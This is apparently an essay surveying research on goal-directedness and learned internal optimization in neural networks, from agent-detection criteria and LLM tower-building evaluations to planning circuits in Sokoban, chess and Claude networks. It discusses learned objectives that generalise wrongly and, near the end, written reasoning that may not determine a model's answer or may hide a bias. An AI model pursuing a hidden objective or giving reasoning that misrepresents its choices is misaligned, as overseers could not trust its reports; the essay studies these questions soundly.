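In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed an experimental criterion under which a system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its policy. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They argue that a test like Orseau and colleagues' could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what the system actually does.

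The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up where it aims 75 per cent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. We can change either probability, let the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and see what it does.

| Lands where it aims | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese if it aims right | If it aims left |
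|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that switches to the left in the second and third rows passes the test. Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If we make the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse lands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means. MacDermott and colleagues' score cannot separate the two. They prove that a system that influences its goal only through certain intermediate steps scores at least as high for those steps as for the goal.

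A thrown stone responds to change. If gravity were half as strong, it would follow a different curve, and the action would be stationary on that curve too. Kenton and colleagues exclude the stone with a second condition, that the response must disappear when the system's behaviour no longer has any effects. A mouse stops adapting to the ice if nothing depends on where it goes, but a stone would respond to weaker gravity even if its flight affected nothing else.

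We can also change the effects of the throw without changing the throw. Suppose gravity were half as strong above 4 metres. A ball that leaves the hand at 10 metres per second would then return after 2.9 seconds instead of 2. If the ball aimed to return after 2 seconds, it would have to leave the hand more slowly, but it leaves at the speed the thrower gives it. The thrower could learn to throw more gently, and so would pass the test.

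Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most policies that come from reinforcement learning. The finished policy alone is not an agent because it is frozen, but the policy together with its training process is, because training adapts to different effects.

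This does not settle whether the finished network is itself an optimizer. A chess program whose rules are fixed in its code will fail the test if we change how the knight moves, even though it compares moves, whereas a program that reads the rules before each game will pass. The criterion therefore depends on whether a system can be informed of the change as well as on whether it pursues a goal. A language model's parameters are also fixed, but a user can tell it in a prompt that "left" now means "right".

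MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, raise further objections. The method requires someone to label which variables are mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and which are ordinary events. They show that whether a situation contains an agent can depend on these labels. They also prefer to measure goal-directedness by degree rather than give a yes-or-no answer. They acknowledge that their own score describes behaviour only in the situations where they measured it, and suggest that adding interventions might help.

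### Language models that stop measuring

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it does not use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 per cent per measurement. A random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 centimetres but builds towers of 16.5, it gains 1.5 centimetres over the random average out of a possible 2, so its score is 0.75.

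To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first tested its skills separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the whole task, assuming the model measured as well as it had in the separate test. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task with 3, 4 and 5 blocks. Other tasks were to plan two towers of nearly equal height, to build them despite random disturbances, and to do everything at once.

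Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 centimetres. The errors were about a centimetre, so only the second block clearly differed from the others. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built the tower without doing so, and the result was poor.

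The longer conversation does not fully explain the drop, because the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same stages one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the others when they also had to plan them, so their scores were lower.

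These models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The method is still useful, but it measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and a model that balances accuracy against length will seem to pursue the goal only partly. A network that skilfully pursued an objective of its own would score low for the same reason.

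In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigated mazes drawn in text. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This is good evidence that its moves depended on where the goal was rather than on a habit such as going right.

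In another maze, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door before it could reach the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the experimenters removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

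Kenton and colleagues recommend experiments like removing the door. A system that seeks the key only to open the door should stop seeking it once the door is gone. The model mostly stopped, but not entirely. A weak preference for keys themselves would produce these results, and so would a rule of thumb that keys are worth having. The instructions also explained what keys do, which may have drawn the model's attention to them.

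### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and keeps exactly the same goal in new environments, and the observer can freely design those environments. These strong assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assumed only that some internal model of the world guides the agent, and derived bounds on what we can infer from its past behaviour about how it will behave in a new environment. For example, a mouse that always turns right may want the cheese and believe it is on the right, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the left. We can't distinguish these explanations by watching it turn right, however many times it does so.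 If we then show it cheese on the left, it will turn left in the first case and keep turning right in the second.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples are not very damaging. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. In both cases every policy, including random behaviour, achieves the same utility. Knowing the goal therefore does not help predict behaviour, and MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a score of zero. That score is right, because the behaviour contains no evidence of a goal.

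Their argument about fine distinctions is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow, and it may want to eat it now or later. For any goal we name, we can add a condition that is consistent with everything the mouse has done so far. The program on the cliff grid showed this problem on a small scale, when its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the real one. Experiments can remove particular ambiguities, for example by offering the mouse yellow wax, but no finite number of experiments will remove them all.

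In another example, two mice compete for one piece of cheese. If the first mouse turns away, the second has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first can anticipate this. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring groups of AI systems, but a quantity that is hard to calculate may still be objective.

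The ambiguity does not show that goals exist only for an observer. The puck on the ice moves at 2 metres per second or stands still, depending on who measures it, but its speed is definite once we choose the observer. The mouse's score is likewise definite once we fix the outcomes and the possible utilities. Physics has a rule for converting one observer's speeds into another's, and nobody has such a rule for goals, as Rajcic and Søgaard could point out. But this is a gap in the theory of goals, and whether the mouse turns round when we move the cheese does not depend on anyone's framework.

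Rajcic and Søgaard support their position with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups that a straight boundary could separate, but the groups' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard then trained probes, small models that take a network's parameters as input and predict which task it learned. Linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance on networks left out of the probes' training. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals.

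The experiment cannot support that conclusion. A network's parameters determine how it sorts every point, so unless the same solution works for both tasks, anyone could identify the task by running the network on points from each. The parameters would then contain the information, and the probes would have failed to extract it.

A tiny network shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies its input by two parameters, u and v, and that the first task needs a positive product uv and the second a negative one. Training on the first task may end with u = 2 and v = 3, or with u = −2 and v = −3. Training on the second may end with 2 and −3, or with −2 and 3. No linear probe can sort all four pairs correctly, although the sign of uv always identifies the task. A non-linear probe could learn this case, but in a larger network the answer depends on a sum of many such products, which may be hard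 to learn from 1,000 examples. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that their probes may have failed because of the kinds of pattern they learn most easily, but they take the failure of both as a sign of something deeper.

The networks are also poor examples of systems with goals. Each turns a point into a label in a single pass, without comparing options or steering towards anything. The experiment does give some support to the narrower claim that networks can do the same task with very different parameters, so a probe that reads raw parameters may not work on a new network. Arghal and colleagues instead probed the internal activity of a single network while it worked, and could decode roughly where the network represented the goal in the maze.

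Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study AI systems in realistic simulations with many agents, and to look for features such as persistence without attributing goals to the systems. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that no one had thought to test for. But a simulation also gives only a sample of behaviour, so it could miss a wrong goal like the warehouse robot's.

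## Looking for optimization inside trained networks, 2019–2026

Besides observing a network's behaviour, researchers with access to the network can read its internal activity, often with a probe, and alter that activity to see whether the behaviour changes. They have done this with networks that solve regression problems, play games and write text.

### One layer and one step of gradient descent

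A language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, even though its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. One proposed explanation is that the model carries out a small optimization as it reads, fitting a rule to the examples.

Most language models are transformers, networks built around attention layers. In an attention layer, each earlier item in the text supplies a key and a value, and the current item supplies a query. The layer multiplies the query by each key and uses the products as weights in a sum of the values. Standard attention first converts the products into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the products unchanged, which makes the algebra easier.

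Suppose a prompt contains several pairs of numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and asks for the y that goes with a new x. We could fit the rule y = wx by minimising the loss

L = ½ Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)²

The slope of L with respect to w is −Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ. If w starts at 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new x is then

wx = η Σ yᵢxᵢx

An attention layer with keys xᵢ, values ηyᵢ and query x outputs the sum of (ηyᵢ)(xᵢx), which is the same expression.

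For example, let the pairs be (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and let the new x be 4. The best w is 2, so the right answer is 8. With a step size of 0.05, the layer multiplies the query by the keys to get 4, 8 and 12, multiplies the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 by these numbers, and adds the products to get 5.6. One step of gradient descent takes w from 0 to 1.4, and 1.4 times 4 is also 5.6. The table shows what further steps would do.

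| Steps | w | Loss | Prediction for x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.52 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.23 | 7.28 |
| 3 | 1.946 | 0.02 | 7.78 |

A stack of layers can take the later steps if each layer also subtracts the current w's prediction from each y, so that the next layer works on the remaining errors.

This identity is not enough to call a single layer an optimizer by mechanism. The layer never calculates the loss or tries a second value of w. We could also describe it as a memory that recalls the three answers and weights each according to its key. It may not contain w at all, because programs can compute the same function through different steps. One program could first add up the products of keys and values, store the result as w = 1.4, and then multiply it by 4. Another could first multiply each key by 4 and reach 5.6 without ever storing 1.4.

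The identity also holds in the other direction. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older result that any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same outputs as a memory of everything the layer saw in training, if the memory uses linear attention with the past inputs as keys and the past error signals as values. Anyone who can look inside can tell the two apart, because an ordinary layer keeps a table of fixed size while the memory grows with every example. But the algebra alone isn't enough to distinguish them, just as the agreement between Newton's law and stationary action isn't enough to establish which explains the other.

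A stack that takes three steps is more plausibly an optimizer, because each layer improves the previous layer's candidate by an amount that depends on the remaining error.

### Networks trained to continue sequences

Someone could choose a transformer's parameters by hand to make it carry out these steps. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used artificial sequences to investigate whether ordinary training produces such parameters. In the simplest sequences, each item followed from the one before by a linear rule. Every sequence had a different rule, so the network had to infer it from the earlier items to predict the next one.

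After training, a single layer of linear attention had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best step size and starting point, and its parameters had the pattern that the algebra requires. The match in parameters is stronger evidence than matching outputs alone, since it also shows which sums the layer performs.

Deeper networks are harder to interpret. In a network with six layers of linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters in each part of a layer with a 16-parameter formula and lose almost no performance. The formula did not exactly match any method they had worked out in theory, so they used probes to look for signs of one that uses most of the layers to rescale the inputs. If one input varies ten times as much as another, an optimization step small enough for the first is far too small for the second. Rescaling lets a single step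 come close to the best fit. Using the probes, they could recover both the rescaled inputs and the next item in the sequence more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones.

Standard transformers with three and seven layers gave similar results. As sequences got longer, their errors fell almost exactly as the errors of three and seven steps of the theoretical method did. The agreement is more convincing because the researchers had tuned that method to predict well, not to imitate the networks. But different methods that approach the best fit tend to have similar errors, so error curves alone are not enough to identify the method a network uses.

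The researchers also replaced one layer at a time with linear attention trained to copy it. When the items had enough dimensions, the replacements worked nearly as well as the originals for every layer but the first. The first layer joined each item to its neighbour, creating the pairs that later layers fit. These results show that most layers behave almost linearly on these sequences. A more direct test of the theory would be to change the fitted rule partway through the network and check whether the predictions follow it.

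Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks had learned to treat every pair of neighbours as an example, so they also predicted x₂ from y₁, although the two were unrelated. For n real examples, there were n − 1 of these false ones, which made the predictions worse and caused the error to rise briefly before it fell. Ordinary least squares makes the same mistake when it is fitted to the same pairs. The error pattern is therefore evidence that the networks fit a rule to neighbouring items, but it does not show whether they do so by gradient descent.

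This is also a small, harmless case of a learned objective going wrong. Minimising the error over all neighbouring pairs suited the training sequences, but the networks kept doing it on a task where half of the pairs were meaningless.

Later work has found that the method a network learns depends on its training data and may differ from textbook gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the training examples usually vary more in some directions than in others, the learned method can build in the appropriate rescaling and converge much faster on typical prompts. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) considers problems where the answer is one of two categories rather than a number. The trained one-layer transformer takes one step of normalised gradient descent on these problems, although its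 training examples came from ordinary gradient descent.

### Do ordinary language models do this?

Commercial language models are not trained on sequences that follow linear rules. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two claims that earlier papers tended to treat as one: that some set of parameters would make a transformer carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and that the parameters of real language models do so. Evidence for the first claim is only weak evidence for the second.

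Their simplest argument is that reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answers, but does not change the result of a gradient step on all the examples together. Suppose that two examples both have x = 1, but y is 0 in one and 10 in the other. A gradient step of size 0.5 on both together takes w from 0 to 5, whichever comes first. Shen and colleagues confirmed that order affects the answers of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, by giving it eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders.

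This rules out gradient descent on all the examples at once, but not every kind. With one step per example, w ends at 5 when the 0 comes first and at 2.5 when the 10 comes first. Transformers that read strictly from left to right may well do something similar. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes theoretical work in which such a transformer carries out gradient descent one example at a time, with steps that never shrink, so it need not settle on the best answer. Shen and colleagues anticipated this objection and found that LLaMA was more sensitive to order than two common versions of gradient descent, which process examples in batches or one at a time.

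They also compared LLaMA's answers with examples in its prompt to its answers after real gradient descent on the same examples. The two procedures favoured different words. On the news task, training on 8 examples gave 42 per cent accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69 per cent. The model generally needed far fewer examples when they were in its prompt, probably because they cue a task it learned in its original training, leaving little to fit.

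These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading a prompt is equivalent to training the whole model on it. But von Oswald and colleagues' theory is about a much smaller model, which exists only in the network's activity. To test that version, Shen and colleagues trained selected parts of LLaMA and again found a mismatch, but they could not try every part. They also pointed out that the simplest construction needs more than 99.99 per cent of certain parameters to be zero, which is far from true of LLaMA. However, a network could spread the same calculation over many parameters, few of which would then be zero.

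*Beyond the Black Box* still lists the mechanism of in-context learning in language models as an open question. Training can produce gradient descent inside a transformer, but nobody has shown that ordinary language models learn from their prompts this way.

### Building the optimization in

There is no such doubt about the language model in *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025), which was designed with layers that solve a least-squares problem at every word in place of standard attention. Each layer looks for the linear rule that best maps all the keys so far to their values, with a penalty on extreme rules. Without the penalty, a layer given the three pairs of numbers above would go straight to w = 2.

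The layer finds its answer with the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to improve an estimate step by step. If it takes no steps, it reduces to a form of linear attention. In the main experiments it took 30 steps. When the researchers cut the number for every layer, predictions got worse, particularly late in a text. When they instead let each layer stop as soon as its error was small enough, it took more steps on harder problems, and the model did as well with about nine steps on average as it had with 30.

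A billion-parameter MesaNet predicted text of the length it had trained on about as well, on average, as a comparable transformer. It was worse at retrieving information from earlier in a prompt, averaging 42 per cent on tests of this skill, against 52 for the transformer.

Each of these layers is an optimizer by mechanism, but engineers wrote the solver. Training determined only the keys and values, and so what each layer fits. MesaNet therefore shows that a network can learn an objective without learning how to minimize it. Von Oswald and colleagues make this distinction when they relate their work to mesa-optimization. MesaNet's objectives also differ greatly from those that worry safety researchers, because they concern the fit between numbers inside a layer and not anything in the outside world.

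### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner may be stuck there for good. One wrong move can make a level impossible to solve, so researchers often use the game to study planning.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban using only reward, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. Another network, with a built-in ability to simulate the game, solved 84 per cent.

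Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist approach" to deciding whether the network was planning. They preferred a definition of planning that would not exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. So they looked for three signs of planning in their network's behaviour: success on unfamiliar levels, efficient learning from limited data, and better play with more time to compute. The network showed all three. But a big enough table of stored moves could pass at least the first test, so the results did not establish how the network chose its moves.

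Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They first trained probes to predict from the network's activity, for each square of the board, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second set of probes did the same for the player's own steps. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it probably could not have worked out a solution by itself, and probes given the board instead of the network's activity did much worse.

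When the probes' readings are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets, usually with a few gaps or mistakes. The routes grow over successive rounds of processing, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network starts planning an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues then steered the network by altering these internal plans on 200 levels they had made for the purpose.

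Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on standard difficult levels. They altered the network's activity just enough to change a probe's reading, and counted how often the next move changed to match. The prediction score in the table, out of 100, accounts for both missed and false predictions.

| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Moves changed as intended |
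|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86 | 49% |
| Direction of the player's steps | 72 | 7% |
| Which box comes next | 74 | 5% |
| Which target comes next | 54 | 5% |

The second and third rows show why a successful probe is not enough to establish that a network uses the information the probe finds. The network's activity contained good information about which box it would push next, but changing that information hardly affected its moves. The probe may have been reading a by-product of the decision rather than its cause.

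The effect was much larger for box pushes. Many of the failures happened when the edit called for a foolish move, such as pushing a box against a wall it could never leave. The success rate rises from 49 to 82 per cent if any of the three alternative directions counts as a success, provided it does not make the level unsolvable in this way. When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

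Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the network sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. It appears to do this because circling gives it time to finish its plan. The plan improves about 60 per cent faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers showed the network the opening position six extra times before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

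### How the plan forms

A network can have a plan that influences its actions without searching among alternatives. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as producing several possible plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time, and no number that stood for a plan's value. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense.

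A year later several of the same researchers changed their minds. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the network's parameters as well as its activity. Its memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of these channels store the plan. In one of them, for instance, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right, and anyone can read this without a probe.

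To check that the network relies on these channels, they erased the information the channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting them respond to the current position. The share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent. It fell by 11 per cent when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41 per cent when, for a fair comparison, they erased 37 plan channels chosen at random. Writing a new direction into the channels for boxes and the player changed the move as intended 88 per cent of the time.

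For the player's own steps, edits based on the 2024 probe had succeeded only 21 per cent of the time, even by the more generous count. Editing the channels for those steps directly raised this to 53 per cent. The network did use the information, but the probe had given weight to channels that only correlated with it. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use the information being edited.

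The parameters explain how the plan grows. One group starts short pieces of route next to boxes and targets. Another extends each piece one square at a time in the same direction, or turns if the way ahead is blocked. At a wall, the numbers become negative. The same parameters carry these negative values back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. Where two routes lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this, both routes stayed active.

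The researchers also used what they had learned to improve the network. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes tended to fade on bigger ones. Strengthening the parameters that extend routes by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. This success would be hard to explain if their account of the mechanism were badly wrong. They found the same kinds of parameters in four other networks they had trained separately.

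### Is there an objective as well as a plan?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist and that this network is one. Before it acts, the network produces alternative routes, rejects those that hit an obstacle and selects among the rest, and no one programmed it to do so. This makes it an optimizer by mechanism in a fairly ordinary sense.

The definition Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019 also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for one is mixed. The researchers argue that the numbers in the plan channels work like a score. Targets make them positive, obstacles make them negative, and the network follows the plan with the higher number. But these numbers do not follow the reward used in training. Each step reduced that reward by 0.1, so a score that followed it would be lower for longer routes. The plan channels don't record length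 at all, and when two routes are otherwise equal, a bias in the parameters determines which one the network takes.

The network still tends to take short routes because they are completed sooner. If each route grows by one square at each end in every round, a route of 6 squares joins up after three rounds. A route of 10 squares would need five, and by then the shorter one has suppressed it. The researchers used this explanation to make the network take the longer of two routes.

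The Sokoban network can be described as minimising the length of its routes, though it never calculates length. Light is similar in Huygens's account, where it takes the quickest path though nothing measures the time. Unlike light, the network holds the competing routes in memory before any box moves, and editing that memory changes where the boxes go.

We also can't tell exactly what the network is aiming for just by finding its plan. Each kind of square has its own colour in the pictures the network receives, and the parameters that start routes backwards from targets respond to colour. Like the warehouse robot, the network would presumably head for the wrong places if a new version of the game used the target colour for something else. But here someone who had read the parameters could predict the mistake.

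### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, when it has to choose a move in a single pass. In positions where the network could identify one clearly best line of play, a simple probe of the network predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

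They also altered the network's activity one square at a time. Changes on squares that mattered only for later moves in the line disrupted its choice of the first move unusually strongly, which makes it unlikely that the probe had found only a by-product. The result also casts doubt on the idea that a network that picks a move in one pass must rely on stored responses, since its successive layers could perform some calculation.

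However, looking ahead along one good line does not require comparing several. A chess player who has learned that a certain sacrifice usually leads to mate may picture the mate without considering alternatives. The chess study is good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one. The Sokoban studies go further because they also show how rival plans compete.

### Planned rhymes and maps of mazes

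In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a language model can plan ahead even though it writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity contained representations of possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

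The edit changed the whole line, not just its last word, which is evidence that the model used the planned word to choose the words before it. The model also seems to have held more than one candidate word at once. The experiment provides less evidence about how it chose between them, or whether it scored them by any criterion. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind rest on effects measured in particular prompts, whereas an analysis of a network's parameters applies to every input.

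Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, the model they had tested in mazes with useful and useless keys. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, so they could compare its internal activity before and after the reasoning. They first tried to decode a map of the maze from this activity. Before the reasoning, a nonlinear probe identified up to 76 per cent of squares correctly, compared with only 39 per cent for a linear probe in mazes of the same size. The decoded map was imprecise. On the largest mazes, the most likely positions for the player and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, and walls were often missing.

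They then checked whether the model's moves made sense on this map. About 83 per cent did, as did 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze. The researchers infer that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but with only four possible moves, some of the wrong ones would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The real maze also predicted the moves slightly better than the map did, so the map is at best an imperfect copy of the information the model uses.

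Another probe was used to read the next ten moves at once. It could not use its earlier predictions to make later ones, and larger versions did not consistently perform better, which suggests that the probe was not solving the mazes itself.

| What the probe read correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of the map | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 42% | 66% |

After the reasoning, the probe could read the next move from the network's activity more accurately, but the map less accurately. Activity from before the reasoning was better for predicting five or more moves, though the probe got the first five moves right in only 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

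Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by replacing parts of its activity with activity from a maze in which the player or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, did not change the moves. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at the words that described the maze or just before the answer. The maps and plans may therefore be by-products, or the model may keep the same information in many places, so that changing one copy has no effect. The experiments on this model do not distinguish between these explanations, so they are considerably weaker evidence of internal planning than the work on Sokoban.

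### Search in written reasoning

Looking for optimization inside a single pass can make us overlook a more obvious kind, which happens across many passes. Suppose someone asks a language model for the cheapest of three routes. The model writes that the first costs £12, the second £9 and the third £14, and then that the second is best. It produces each word in a separate pass through the network, and each pass can use the words already written. The model and its text together have listed the options, scored them and picked the one with the best score. That makes the combination an optimizer by mechanism, even if none of the network's layers ever compares two routes, just as a person who needs paper to do long division is still doing the division.

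Many current models do this at length. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning and sometimes finds a mistake in its written reasoning and starts again. Such models write their comparisons in plain language, whereas a chess program's are hidden in its memory. The objective is often in plain language too. It usually comes from the prompt, so a user can change what the model searches for by replacing "cheapest" with "fastest".

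The written comparison may not determine the answer. In Everitt and colleagues' experiment with blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not follow its own written advice to measure again. A model's choice of route might also be fixed before it starts to write, even if it then lists the others. We can test this as we did with the Sokoban plans, by changing the text. If we raise the second route's price from £9 to £19 before the model reaches its conclusion, a model that relies on the comparison should switch to the first route. If it still recommends the second, the comparison did not determine its answer.

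The mazes offer some indirect evidence that GPT-OSS-20B chooses its move while writing its reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, it gave almost all of the probability to a single move, so it had decided before it wrote its answer. The probe's better reading of the next move also fits this view. But the results would look similar if the model had partly made its choice beforehand and only confirmed it in the text, since the probe could already read the next move 42 per cent of the time before the reasoning began.

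Even when the comparison is genuine, the text may omit some of what shapes it. A model biased towards one railway company could list only that company's routes and then choose the cheapest. Changing the prices would confirm that it was minimising cost among those routes, but would not reveal the bias. To discover it, we would have to find out why the model never listed the other routes, and the answer may lie inside the network.
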